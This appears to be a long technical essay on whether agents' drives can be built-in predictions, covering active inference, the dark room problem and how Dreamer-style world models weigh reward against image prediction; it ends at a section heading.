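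The reply also raises the question of whether "prediction" is still the right word. Demski noted that many animals get far less sex than would satisfy them, so a set point for sex would be a prediction that is nearly always wrong. Evolution selected it for helping animals reproduce, not for its accuracy. Another participant suggested that a model is a prediction if the agent adjusts it to fit reality, and an intention if the agent adjusts reality to fit it. Worley was happy to say "set point" instead, and acknowledged that he was increasingly thinking of control systems in general. In *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, published that December, he wrote that predictive coding had helped him find his position but was not central to it. His main point was that human values are rooted in valence, the positive or negative quality of experience.

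Demski also objected on the basis of curiosity. Researchers often improve reinforcement learning agents by rewarding them for reaching surprising states, so evolution might well have given animals a similar drive. Worley suggested that one control system could expect a certain amount of error and send out negative signals when there was too little. Demski answered that every other part would still be steering towards predictability, so this one would have to outweigh or outmanoeuvre them all. He admitted that this somewhat overstated his case, since curiosity probably doesn't drive animals to seek the greatest possible error.

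### Drives that judge plans

In a different reply, a participant accepted that some architectures would ignore their fixed parts but denied that the brain is one of them. The reply used a model from the participant's earlier essay, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, which described it as a best guess by someone without formal training in neuroscience. In this model, a single predictive system represents the world and generates actions. Smaller subprograms each track a variable, such as hunger or social status, and signal an error when it departs from the desired state. They also signal errors about future states, so if the predictive system considers a plan that would leave the animal hungry, the hunger subprogram signals an error before the animal moves.

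Suppose the gauge reads 7, and the animal expects it to reach 9 if the animal stays in the nest and 4 if it crosses to the feeder. The predictive system may assign equal confidence to both forecasts, so prediction error alone doesn't favor either plan. The hunger subprogram, whose target reading is 0, computes an error of 9 for the nest and 4 for the feeder, so the animal goes to the feeder.

Demski asked whether and how credit assignment would determine each subprogram's voting power. If credit went to whichever subprograms were active when a reward arrived, he said, short-sighted ones would undercut those that gave up a small reward now for a larger one later. He compared this to elected officials neglecting policies whose benefits would come after their term. The participant answered that, in the model, one planner does all the planning and a committee of subprograms rewards it, so the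 subprograms get no credit for good planning.

This answer deals with short-sightedness because the committee can score a whole plan, including what happens late in it, which probably makes it the best of the replies. But it also meets Demski's condition, because the scores that select the plan come from the committee, not from the accuracy of the forecasts. It leaves open how much weight each subprogram gets when, say, hunger and fatigue favour different plans. It also doesn't explain how a hardwired subprogram could detect that a plan leads to hunger when the plan is in a form that the brain had to learn. Byrnes's Thought Assessors, the circuits that learn to predict innate signals, are one possible solution to this second problem.

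### Fixed outputs and fixed weights

Demski extended his argument to artificial neural networks, saying that freezing a sub-network makes its signal useless to the neurons that receive it. That is true if freezing means holding the output constant. But in machine learning, freezing part of a network usually means that training no longer changes its weights. That part still responds to its inputs, and its output can be very useful.

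Engineers often fix one part of a network and train the rest. For example, they freeze the weights of a pretrained image encoder and train a small new network on its output. The new network may get all its information about the image from the frozen encoder. In a random-feature network, the weights into the hidden layer are random and never change, and training adjusts only the weights from that layer to the output. Such networks can still learn to predict well if the hidden layer is large enough.

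A single frozen unit can make the difference between failure and success. Suppose a door is open when exactly one of two lamps is lit. Write x₁ and x₂ for the lamps, with 1 for lit and 0 for dark, and y for the door, with 1 for open. If all four combinations are equally common, a predictor that can only add up weighted inputs and an offset does no better than to answer 0.5 every time, with an average squared error of 0.25. Now add a frozen unit h that outputs 1 when both lamps are lit and 0 otherwise. The predictor can learn

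y = x₁ + x₂ − 2h,

which is always right. It gives the frozen unit more weight than either lamp. If the unit's output had been stuck at 1, the error would have stayed at 0.25.

A hunger circuit with fixed weights would likewise produce a signal that rises and falls with the state of the body. That signal would be useful to the predictive parts whenever it carried information that their other inputs lacked. Even a fixed prediction can produce an informative signal if the circuit passes on the prediction error. If the prediction is a body temperature of 37 degrees, the error is −1 when the body is at 36 and +1 when it is at 38, so any part that receives the error can recover the temperature. Demski's claim that the other parts stop using the fixed part therefore holds only if the fixed part's output is constant, or at least adds no information to their other inputs.

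His claim that nothing works to make the fixed prediction true does not depend on the network's output being constant. A network could use the temperature error to predict shivering very accurately without ever moving the animal somewhere warmer. The claim does assume that training scores each output only on its accuracy, never on its later effects on the world, and that no hardwired circuit or external plan evaluator turns the error into action.

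Training the network to reduce the fixed part's error would not necessarily solve the problem either. Suppose a frozen hunger circuit reads a blood-sugar estimate from another part of the network, and training adjusts that part to lower the circuit's error. The quickest way may be to raise the estimate while the animal goes on starving. To prevent this, the designer has to connect the circuit to a sensor that the network cannot alter, and give the network credit for actions that change the sensor's reading.

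## Agents whose preferences are built-in expectations

Worley's proposal drew on *predictive processing*, a family of neuroscientific theories in which the brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses and works to reduce the error in those predictions. The most ambitious versions explain everything the brain does as reducing this error, including making a person eat when hungry.

On this view, the brain is a stack of levels (Sims, 2017, *The Problems with Prediction*). Each level predicts the activity of the level below, and the lowest level predicts sensory input. When a prediction fails, the error travels upwards and the level above revises its expectations. These expectations also resolve ambiguous sensory input. A clang from behind a door marked "kitchen" sounds like pots and pans because the listener expects them there.

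*Active inference* extends this account to movement. The body can also remove a prediction error by changing what the senses detect. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the muscles until the sensations match the prediction. In this account, a drive is an expectation, such as "my temperature is 37 degrees", which the animal makes true by shivering or moving into the sun.

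### Two ways to remove an error

Suppose an animal expects a temperature of 37 degrees and its sensors read 35. How much each number counts depends on its *precision*, which is the inverse of its variance. If the expectation has precision 9 and the reading has precision 1, the best estimate is

(9 × 37 + 1 × 35) / (9 + 1) = 36.8.

The estimate is 0.2 degrees from the expectation and 1.8 from the reading. Squaring these errors and weighting them by precision gives 9 × 0.2² + 1 × 1.8² = 3.6. Apart from constants, this total is the animal's *free energy*, which the brain minimizes according to active inference. Free energy is an upper limit on *surprise*, the same negative log probability used as the prediction loss for a network that outputs probabilities.

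The total falls to zero if the animal warms up to 37 degrees, but it also falls to zero if the animal stays cold and lowers its expectation to 35. Changing an expectation is usually easier than finding a warm place.

Ordinary learning would change the expectation. If each estimate becomes the next expectation, and the sensors keep reading 35, then after n readings the expectation is

35 + 18 / (9 + n).

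The animal's expected body temperature falls to 36°C after nine readings and to 35.1°C after 171. The error that should make the animal shiver shrinks at the same rate, so the animal ends up cold and correctly expecting to be cold. The expectation can work as a drive only if it isn't updated by the readings it is meant to change.

### Protecting the expectation

Predictive processing already has a mechanism that could provide this protection, *precision weighting*, which normally helps the brain separate signal from noise. Sims compares this to estimating the long-term growth of tourism in Rio de Janeiro, where a count taken during the Olympics should barely change the estimate. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), propose that some expectations about the body have high precision from birth, so that contrary readings hardly affect them.

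With a precision of 9,000 instead of 9, nine readings of 35 lower the expectation by only 0.002 degrees, but 9,000 readings still lower it to 36. Higher precision slows the drift, which may be enough during a brief chill but not if the animal is cold all winter. The drift stops only if the expectation is exempt from learning.

*Sensory attenuation* temporarily protects a prediction by lowering the precision of the senses during an action. When the brain predicts a raised arm, the sensory input at first still indicates that the arm is down. If the prediction is 90 degrees with precision 1 and the reading is 0 degrees with precision 9, the estimate, an average weighted by precision, is 9 degrees, and the prediction is lost before the arm moves. With the precisions swapped, the estimate is 81 degrees, and the prediction lasts long enough for the reflexes to raise the arm.

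Attenuation weakens a lasting drive. If the precision of the cold animal's temperature reading drops from 1 to 0.01, the expectation stays very close to 37, but the weighted error falls from 3.6 to 0.04, leaving almost nothing for shivering to reduce. To preserve the drive, the circuits that move the body would need to respond to the full error even while perception discounts it. Active inference could then avoid Demski's objection that the rest of a network learns to ignore a fixed part, but the drive would depend on this wiring as well as on the prediction.

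Precision also has to change with circumstances. Van de Cruys and colleagues explain a hunger strike by saying that the striker's social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than the bodily ones. But something has to raise that precision. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum warn that if people can adjust precision to suit themselves, the explanation implicitly reintroduces desire.

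### Preferences inside expected free energy

Junker and colleagues argue that "predictive processing" covers two theories with different accounts of motivation. The older one relies on *optimistic priors*. The animal stubbornly expects a full stomach, and a world in which it can get one, and acts to make these expectations true. The temperature example works the same way.

The agent's optimistic expectations have to come from somewhere. In 2009, Karl Friston, the neuroscientist most closely associated with the theory, and his colleagues simulated an agent that first watched the correct sequence of actions without being able to intervene. Once it could act, it made its observations match the sequence it had learned to expect. Its expectations were useful because the experimenters had chosen what it would see.

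The newer version, which Junker and colleagues trace to work by Friston's group in 2015, has the agent compare plans by their *expected free energy*. Ovalle and Lucas (2020), in *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control*, write it for a plan π and a future moment τ as

G(π, τ) = −E[ln p(o)] − E[KL( q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) )],

where o is what the agent observes at τ, s is the state of the world at τ, and E averages over the observations the agent expects if it follows the plan. Lower values are better.

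The distribution p(o) encodes the agent's preferences by giving high probability to the observations the agent is supposed to bring about. The first term, often called *instrumental value*, is the average surprise, under p(o), of the observations the agent expects from the plan. The second, the *epistemic value*, is how much the agent expects to learn, measured by comparing its belief about the world before the observation, q(s | π), with its belief afterwards, q(s | o, π). The agent chooses each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−βG), where G is summed over future moments and a larger β makes the agent favour the best plan more strongly.

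Junker and colleagues divide the same quantity into *risk* and *ambiguity*. Risk is the divergence between the outcomes a plan is expected to produce and the preferred ones, and it is the only part that includes the preference. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the observations that would remain even if the agent knew the state of the world.

Consider the simulated animal at its fork. It expects to end up fed with probability 0.8 if it goes to the feeder and 0.1 if it goes to the nest, and it has nothing to learn from either trip. If p(o) is 0.9 for "fed" and 0.1 for "hungry", the feeder scores

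0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 0.54,

while the nest scores 2.08. With β = 1, the animal chooses the feeder 82% of the time. If p(o) is instead 0.5 for each outcome, both plans score 0.69 and the animal chooses at random. And if p(o) is 0.1 for "fed" and 0.9 for "hungry", it chooses the nest 82% of the time. Its forecasts are equally accurate in all three cases, so prediction alone doesn't supply the preference.

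*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* draws the same distinction more generally. An agent without preferences reaches its lowest free energy when its beliefs fit the world, while one with preferences must also reach the outcomes it prefers.

Standard versions of these agents store the preference separately from the expectations they learn. Junker and colleagues describe three tables of numbers. Table A holds the probability of each observation in each state of the world, B the probability of moving from one state to another under each plan, and C the preferred outcomes. The usual learning rules update A and B from experience but do not change C. An agent that prefers red but only encounters blue will therefore learn to expect blue everywhere while still preferring red. Similarly, a temperature preference of 37 stored in C would stay at 37 however many readings of 35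 the agent received.

Proponents often describe C as a set of "prior beliefs". Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that there is no essential difference between a goal and a prediction. This is true of the mathematics in one sense, because both are probability distributions. But the same mathematics can represent any goal at all. If U(o) is the utility of an observation, meaning a number for how good it is, set

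p(o) = exp(U(o)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The surprise −ln p(o) is then −U(o) plus a constant, so minimizing average surprise is the same as maximizing average utility. A preference of 0.9 for "fed" and 0.1 for "hungry" gives being fed a utility advantage of ln 9, or about 2.2.

The agent's values lie in the standard it uses to measure error, and the same procedure can reduce error against any standard. If the standard is recorded behaviour, the agent imitates the recording. If it is a body temperature of 37°C, the agent tries to stay at that temperature, but if it is 20°C, the agent tries to get dangerously cold. Calling the standard a prior doesn't explain why it contains one goal instead of another.

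### The dark room problem

Worley faced the *dark room problem*, the objection that an agent minimizing surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark discussed it in a 2012 paper written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, as the physicist, answered that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as its sensations. He distinguished H(s), the variability of the sensory signals themselves, from H(s | m), the average surprise they cause in an agent with model m.

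Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the rest equally among 16 lit scenes. In a place where those scenes alternate at random, the signals have an entropy of 4 bits, and the animal's average surprise is about 4.0 bits. In a dark room the signals have no entropy, but the surprise is 6.6 bits at every moment, so the animal should leave. A cave-dwelling species whose model makes darkness likely should stay, and Friston pointed out that such species exist.

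This answer works only while the animal's expectations stay fixed. If the animal learned from its time in the dark and raised the probability it assigns to darkness to 99%, its surprise would fall to about 0.01 bits, and it would no longer have a reason to leave. This is the same as the temperature problem, with light in place of warmth.

Thornton, the information theorist, worried that the explanation was circular. The theory fits any behaviour if the agent can have any model, but predicts that the agent will stay in a dark room if its only model is the frequencies of its sensations. Friston accepted that the explanation was a tautology and compared it to natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. Clark, the philosopher, valued how the principle unifies biology, but doubted that it would directly explain all the details of the human mind.

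Sun and Firestone revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They argued that hunger need not drive the animal out of the room, because hunger is predictable too. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagined forecasting his own decline: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

Sun and Firestone also asked why a thirsty animal that predicts it is drinking should drink rather than revise the prediction. Making "I drink when I'm thirsty" unrevisable doesn't help much, because thirsty people sometimes don't drink, such as when the water is unsafe or they are on a religious fast or hunger strike. Adding an exception for every such case would turn the prediction into a description of what people do. They compared this to behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. B. F. Skinner said that people talk to themselves because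 they reinforce themselves, an answer that could cover any behaviour.

Klein objects that predictions can't replace desires. In his unpublished note *Predictive Processing* (2020), he remarks that the theory has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals". Junker and colleagues present his argument as a dilemma. To produce action, a prediction must resist revision, since otherwise the agent could remove the error by changing the prediction instead of acting. But to account for people who learn that something is no longer worth having, the same prediction must be open to revision. An agent with separate desires can learn that its tap water is contaminated and stop wanting it without changing its other beliefs.

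Van de Cruys and colleagues replied that expectations vary in precision, or how firmly they resist evidence, and that the brain learns when to act on an expectation and when to give it up. Their example is a child who aims to be brilliant at mathematics, discovers that she isn't, and revises the expectation, so that a goal turns into a belief. This describes how someone could abandon a goal, but it doesn't explain why the brain should treat hunger differently from a disappointing test result, unless the precisions were already right.

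Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answered with a "Homeostatic Room", a dark room with a drip and a thermostat that meet every bodily need. Most people would still leave. Adding expectations of friends and hikes would explain why, but those expectations count as optimistic only because people want friends and hikes. The second problem is that people act to prevent bad outcomes they expect. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash to prevent it. If predictions fulfil themselves, this person should instead drink more.

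The version with a separate preference table handles this case easily. The forecast of overdrinking is in A and B, while C gives overdrinking a low probability, so taking less cash scores better than taking more. But adopting this solution means accepting Klein's point, because the agent now has something that works like a desire and differs from its beliefs. Junker and colleagues also conclude that these theories probably can't both do without desires and fully explain motivation, and I think that conclusion is hard to avoid.

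*Curious Inferences*, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, offered another reason for an agent to leave the room. An agent that minimizes expected free energy over a long period values information, so it will leave a familiar room and accept more error now in return for less later. In the scheme above, a plan that reveals which of two equally likely corridors holds food improves its score by 0.69, the same amount that each of the two plans at the fork scored without a preference. Sun and Firestone objected that the length of the period is left vague, and that people replay songs they know by heart. Curiosity may get a hungry animal out of the room, but it will send the animal down an unexplored tunnel as readily as to a feeder, and it will stop motivating the animal once there is nothing left to learn.

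### Learning the preference from experience

An agent might still learn its preferences even if they are stored in a separate table. Junker and colleagues discuss 2021 simulations by Noor Sajid and co-authors in which the agent updates its preference table, C, by the same kind of counting it uses to learn about the world, so it comes to prefer the outcomes it has observed more often. In an environment where the agent met obstacles more often than the goal, it learned to seek out the obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare it to a diner who happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that it must be their favourite, and eats it every night from then on.

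Ovalle and Lucas had more success with a similar rule. Their agent plays Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to keep flapping to stay in the air and steer through gaps between pipes. The game normally gives a point for each gap, but the researchers withheld the points from the agent. They gave it the positions of the bird and the pipes, along with a signal v that was 1 while the bird was still in the game and 0 afterward, but no indication that 1 was better.

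The agent estimated θ, the probability that v is 1, from its recent readings, and used the estimate as its preference distribution. The surprise of a new reading is

−[v ln θ + (1 − v) ln(1 − θ)].

Let θ be the probability the agent assigns to a reading of 1. At θ = 0.5, both readings have a surprise of 0.69, so the agent has no preference. If 39 of the last 40 readings were 1, then θ is 0.975, so another 1 has a surprise of 0.025 and a 0 has a surprise of 3.7. The agent also learned a model of how the game responds to its actions, which it used to generate possible plans and score them by expected free energy.

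Before it had any skill, the bird survived for roughly 19 to 62 time steps because of how the game works. That was long enough to fill its record with 1s and give it a preference for staying in the game. As its model improved, it became better at avoiding the surprising 0, and the longer flights strengthened the preference. Ovalle and Lucas averaged the results over ten training runs, all in this one game.

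The agent therefore learned a useful preference from its own experience, without a reward or a set point. But its designers helped it a good deal by choosing v as the signal to keep predictable and building the planner that acts on it. The signal was also unusually suitable, because an agent collects most of its readings while it is still in the game, so "still here" is almost certain to be the most common one. Ovalle and Lucas acknowledge that the early readings have to be favourable, and that it is unclear which internal signals a simulated agent should have.

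A hunger gauge has no such advantage. If the simulated animal grew up with little food and its gauge read "hungry" in 30 of the last 40 readings, the same rule would give "hungry" a preferred probability of 0.75. The animal would find a full stomach surprising and plan to avoid it. Reward-based regulation of bodily variables avoids this by fixing the set point in advance, so a long famine changes what the animal expects to eat but not its goal.

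## World models that must predict both images and reward

Standard active inference agents keep their preferences in a separate table that learning does not change. Agents in the Dreamer family instead learn to predict reward with the same world model that predicts images. Training therefore pushes the model to keep information about whatever the reward depends on, including hunger. This effect can be very weak, because an image contains thousands of numbers to predict and the reward is only one.

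### How a Dreamer agent learns

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested the third version of Dreamer on more than 150 tasks without changing its settings. Dreamer's world model is made of several networks. An encoder turns the current image x into a compact code z, with some randomness. A recurrent network updates a memory m at every step from the previous code and action. Together, m and z form the *latent state*. Small networks called *heads* read the latent state. One reconstructs the image, another predicts the reward r, and a third predicts c, which is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. Another network, the dynamics predictor, predicts z from m alone, before the encoder has processed the image.

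The dynamics predictor lets the model run without images. It starts from a latent state in the agent's past experience, the policy picks an action, and the model predicts the next latent state and its reward. This repeats for about 16 steps, and a *critic* network estimates the reward that would come after those steps. The policy learns entirely from these imagined sequences. Dreamer therefore uses reward both as a target for the world model and, once predicted, as the training signal for the policy.

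The world model's loss at each step is a sum:

L = −ln p(x | m, z) − ln p(r | m, z) − ln p(c | m, z) + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep.

The first three terms penalize wrong predictions of the image, the reward and the end of the episode. The last two measure how far the dynamics predictor's prediction of z is from the encoder's distribution. L_dyn adjusts the predictor to match the encoder, while L_rep adjusts the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. Neither has any effect when it is below about 1.44 bits. This method, called free bits, stops the encoder from discarding information just to make its codes predictable.

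In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) trained the previous version, DreamerV2, on 55 Atari video games. The policy's errors do not change DreamerV2's world model, so if the model drops hunger from the latent state, the policy cannot restore it.

### A reward loss a hundred times smaller

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and the image loss adds up the squared errors on all of them. If each number is off by about 0.03, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, the total is about 11. If the predicted reward is off by 0.35, its squared error is only 0.12. Eliminating the reward error would therefore lower the combined loss by about as much as reducing the image loss by 1%.

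The imbalance matters because the two losses compete for a limited latent state. In *HarmonyDream*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained DreamerV2 agents to control a simulated robot arm in three tasks from the Meta-world benchmark: pulling up a lever, pulling a handle sideways and hammering in a screw. The reward loss was about a hundredth of the image loss. When they multiplied the reward loss by 10 or 100 instead of the default 1, agents could learn the tasks from considerably less experience.

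A more successful agent sees more successes, so its better predictions could have come from better data. To rule this out, Ma and colleagues trained agents with different reward weights on one fixed set of Lever Pull recordings, 250,000 steps collected while another agent went from poor to good performance. In one selected example, the default agent failed to lift the lever. Its world model had wrongly linked the arm's movements to the lever's, so it mispredicted both the scene and the reward. With a weight of 100, the model correctly tracked whether the lever had moved. A broader measurement supports this example. The researchers trained a probe to recover the true positions of the relevant objects from the latent state, and its error was lower for the agents with a higher reward weight.

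Removing the image loss altogether did not work either. An agent whose world model learned from reward alone did worse, and its results varied widely from run to run. Reward is a single, often uninformative number per step, which is too little to teach a network how to interpret images.

*HarmonyDream* therefore adjusts the weights automatically. For each loss Lᵢ (image, reward and dynamics), the method learns a positive number σᵢ and minimizes

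Σ [Lᵢ / σᵢ + ln(1 + σᵢ)].

Raising σᵢ lowers the weight on that loss but increases the logarithmic term. If that term were ln σᵢ, the best σᵢ would equal the average loss, and every weighted loss would average 1. A tiny reward loss would then get an enormous weight, which can make training unstable. Adding 1 inside the logarithm limits that weight. With an image loss of 10 and a reward loss of 0.1, the method multiplies the image loss by about 0.09 and the reward loss by about 2.7. The weighted losses are about 0.92 and 0.27, so the ratio between them falls from 100 to about 3.4.

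Ma and colleagues report gains of 10 to 69 percentage points on visual robot tasks, and up to 90 on Assembly. DreamerV2 had learned nothing useful on Assembly or Push, while the new agent succeeded more than 90% of the time on Assembly and more than 75% on Push. On RLBench, a second robot benchmark, the success rate rose by 28 points for pushing a button and 50 for reaching a target. Combined with DreamerV3, the method reached 136.5% of average human performance on 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each, a record at the time among methods that do not search ahead.

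The gains were small where the background was plain and the important objects were large. This fits the researchers' explanation, because a model that reconstructs such an image well has usually captured what matters for the task. DreamerV3 uses a different reward loss, which reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it. In RLBench, the reward loss was still about 100 times smaller than the image loss.

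### When predicting observations is enough

These experiments leave open when a model needs the reward loss at all. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, give exact conditions. Let h be the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far, and let φ(h) be the representation that its encoder computes from that history. If the agent takes action a, it receives a reward r and a new observation o′, and its representation becomes z′. The representation predicts observations, its own next state and reward, respectively, if

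P(o′ | h, a) = P(o′ | φ(h), a),

P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | φ(h), a),

E[r | h, a] = E[r | φ(h), a].

Each condition requires that the full history not improve the forecast. Under the first, for example, the history adds no information about the next observation once the representation and the action are known.

A representation that predicts observations also predicts its own next state, provided the encoder can compute that state from the old representation, the action and the new observation, as a recurrent network does. But a representation can predict its own next state without predicting observations. For example, one that never changes predicts itself perfectly but contains no information about the world. Agents that learn by self-prediction therefore need something else to keep their representation informative.

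Predicting reward and the next representation together is enough to work out the *optimal value* Q of each action, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Ni and colleagues also prove a converse. If a representation predicts its own next state and gives the correct optimal values, it must contain the information needed to predict reward, because

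E[r | h, a] = Q(φ(h), a) − γ E[max Q(z′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If eating now has a value of 10, the best action afterwards has a value of 8 and γ is 0.9, the immediate reward must be 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. An agent that learns accurate values may therefore need no separate reward loss.

Predicting observations does not guarantee predicting reward, and Ni and colleagues list reward prediction as a separate requirement for agents that act on a history. The exception is when the current observation reveals the environment's complete state. A representation from which a decoder can reconstruct that observation then satisfies all the other conditions, because it keeps everything the future depends on. Predicting observations is also enough when the action and the next observation determine the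 reward, because the reward can then be worked out from the action and the predicted observation.

### Rewards in the image and rewards in the body

Suppose a lamp shows whether the feeder contains food, and eating always earns the simulated animal a reward of 3. A model that predicts images has to represent the lamp, so a reward head can learn to predict the reward from the latent state even if the encoder is never trained on reward errors.

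Now suppose the feeder is always full and the reward is the fall in the hunger gauge. A hungry animal that eats lowers its gauge from 7 to 4 and earns 3, while a fed animal whose gauge is already at 0 earns nothing. Both see the same food disappear. If the animal is hungry at half of all meals, the best reward forecast from images alone is 1.5, which leaves a squared error of 2.25 at every meal. In imagined experience, a meal therefore earns 1.5 whether the animal is hungry or fed, and the policy learns to visit the feeder equally often in both states.

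Unlike the image loss, the reward loss penalizes the model for losing the gauge. But if the animal eats once every 100 steps, losing the gauge adds an average of only 0.0225 per step to the reward loss, less than 0.2% of the image error in the earlier example. Multiplying the reward loss by 100 raises this penalty to 2.25 per step, which makes the model much more likely to keep the gauge during training. A heavier reward weight could therefore matter more for a bodily reward than it did for the lever, which appeared in the images.

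This reasoning assumes that the model can infer how hungry the animal is. If engineers connect the hunger gauge only to the reward, the model may still infer hunger from the time since the last meal, but its memory has to track that time through hundreds of images that do not depend on it. If nothing in the history indicates hunger, the model can only predict the average reward, whatever the reward weight.

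Connecting the gauge to the encoder also protects its reading, because Dreamer reconstructs all its sensory inputs, including plain numbers. If the model lost a gauge that reads 0 half the time and 7 the other half, this would add a squared error of 12.25 per step, about as much as the entire image. Dreamer first compresses such numbers with a logarithm, which reduces the error to about 1.1, still almost 50 times the average reward error from losing the gauge. Keeping the reading requires little new information at each step, since hunger changes slowly and the memory can mostly predict it. The protection depends on the gauge's scale, so a gauge that runs from 0 to 0.1 would get almost none.

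### Evidence that the reward loss matters little

Hafner and colleagues, who developed Dreamer, found that the 2025 agent's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct images. They trained altered versions of the agent on 14 tasks. In one version, errors in predicting reward and value no longer adjusted the latent state, and in another, reconstruction errors no longer did. Earlier Atari experiments with DreamerV2 had given a similar result. Blocking the image errors lowered the score in 51 of 55 games, whereas blocking the reward errors lowered it in 22, raised it in 15 and made no clear difference in 18.

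These results agree with *HarmonyDream* that a world model learns poorly from reward alone. They conflict with it less than they seem to on the value of the reward loss, because removing a term that contributes perhaps 1% of the total will have little effect, and doesn't show what the term could contribute at a weight of 100. The altered agents also still had a reward head, which learned to predict the reward from whatever the images had put in the latent state. That works when scoring a point coincides with something visible on the screen, as it usually does in Atari games. It would fail for an animal whose meals look the same whether it is hungry or fed.

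A different kind of agent provides stronger evidence against a separate reward loss. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, studied world models that never reconstruct an image. Such a model has a reward loss and a *transition loss*, which measures its error in predicting its own next latent state. Their theory gives both losses a role. If L_R is the largest reward error, L_P the largest transition error and K a limit on how sharply values change between nearby latent states, the model's estimates of value are wrong by at most

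(L_R + γ K L_P) / (1 − γ).

With perfect transitions and γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.1 at every step can distort a value by up to 1. With Dreamer's discount of 0.997, the same error would distort it by about 33. A reward error can therefore add almost nothing to the training loss and still seriously harm the policy.

Gelada and colleagues added the two losses to C51, an existing agent that learns to predict the distribution of future total reward, and trained it on Atari games. The agent performed as well with the transition loss alone as with both losses. With the reward loss alone, its performance collapsed in Seaquest, a submarine game.

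The proof by Ni and colleagues may explain why the transition loss was enough. C51 was already learning values from reward through the same encoder, and accurate values together with a predictable latent state imply that the reward is predictable too. The experiment therefore shows only that a second reward signal may be unnecessary when the agent already learns from reward. When the researchers stopped C51's errors from adjusting the encoder and trained it only on the reward and transition losses, the latent state collapsed to zero for every image. They tried to strengthen the reward signal by increasing the batch size from 32 to 100, but the agent did not match one with a random, untrained encoder until they added a loss for reconstructing the image.

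The pressure to discard information can help when the model does learn. Gelada and colleagues rewarded an agent for running clockwise around a ring in a simple simulated world. With both losses and a latent state of only two numbers, the model recovered the agent's position from the images. When they placed the agent at random on one of four identical rings, matching positions on all four had almost the same latent state, because the choice of ring affected neither the reward nor the agent's movement. An autoencoder trained on the same images produced a less meaningful layout, even when its reconstructions were nearly perfect. The model would probably discard a hunger gauge that had no effect on reward, as it discarded the ring's identity, but it would have to keep one that determined the reward from eating.

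In the same study, C51 did better with the transition loss than with a loss for either reconstructing the current image or predicting the next one. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a model must represent details irrelevant to the game in order to produce accurate images.

### Keeping the details that matter

Recent work has tried to keep the benefits of image prediction while giving small or important details a larger share of the latent state. *FOCUS* (2025) represents the objects a robot handles in a separate part of the model from the rest of the scene. Dreamer often reconstructed a can or a banana as a blur, because getting such a small object wrong added little to the total error. *FOCUS* reconstructed these objects accurately.

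Another option is to improve the predictor overall. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap credit a new training objective and architecture for Dreamer 4's ability to simulate complex interactions between objects. Dreamer 4 began by learning from Minecraft videos without rewards, and it was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game purely from recorded data. Better image prediction should help with a lever or a banana, but it doesn't train a model to represent a bodily state that never affects the images.

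*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) filters the image before it reaches the encoder. It divides each 64-by-64 image into an 8-by-8 grid and uses the previous latent state to set how much of each square passes through. The decoder reconstructs only the filtered image, so the model no longer has to use capacity on the background. A small penalty discourages the filter from letting everything through. To keep the filter from blocking everything, the model must also infer the agent's action from the change between two successive filtered images, a task called *inverse dynamics*.

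The researchers compared this agent with DreamerV3 on six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged figure walk. They ran each task with a plain background and with a photographic one that changed randomly at every step. The returns below are averages over five training runs.

| Task | DreamerV3, plain | TaskSense, plain | DreamerV3, distracting | TaskSense, distracting |
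|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cartpole Swingup | 849.2 | 865.0 | 124.6 | 140.3 |
| Cheetah Run | 885.0 | 754.9 | 267.3 | 401.6 |
| Hopper Hop | 265.8 | 220.9 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Walker Stand | 976.8 | 977.1 | 965.6 | 972.2 |
| Walker Walk | 963.0 | 958.8 | 737.8 | 893.8 |
| Walker Run | 723.9 | 474.0 | 286.2 | 531.2 |
| Mean | 777.3 | 708.4 | 397.0 | 490.2 |

With distracting backgrounds, TaskSense had the higher return on every task, and its mean return was 23% higher, though both agents failed almost completely at Hopper Hop. With plain backgrounds, its mean return was 9% lower, and its return on Walker Run was about a third lower, although Islam and Huber describe the two agents as matched there. The filter probably removes some useful information along with the clutter.

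On the two distracting tasks where the researchers tested it, performance also dropped substantially without inverse dynamics, and the filter no longer picked out the moving limbs consistently. TaskSense therefore selects mainly for information that reveals the agent's actions rather than information that predicts reward. Islam and Huber acknowledge that the two can differ, as they do for the simulated animal at its fork. Two successive images already show whether the animal turned left or right, and its hunger adds 0 bits of information about the turn. Inverse dynamics would therefore help the model retain the corridor walls but not the gauge.

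## Sequence models told how good the outcome should be

A Dreamer agent predicts reward, while another family of agents receives it as an input. Their model is given the total reward in the rest of a recording and predicts the action that came next. A hunger gauge may add nothing to this prediction, because it describes only the present. Future reward depends partly on the next action, so it can provide information about that action that the camera image lacks.

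### Predicting an action from its outcome

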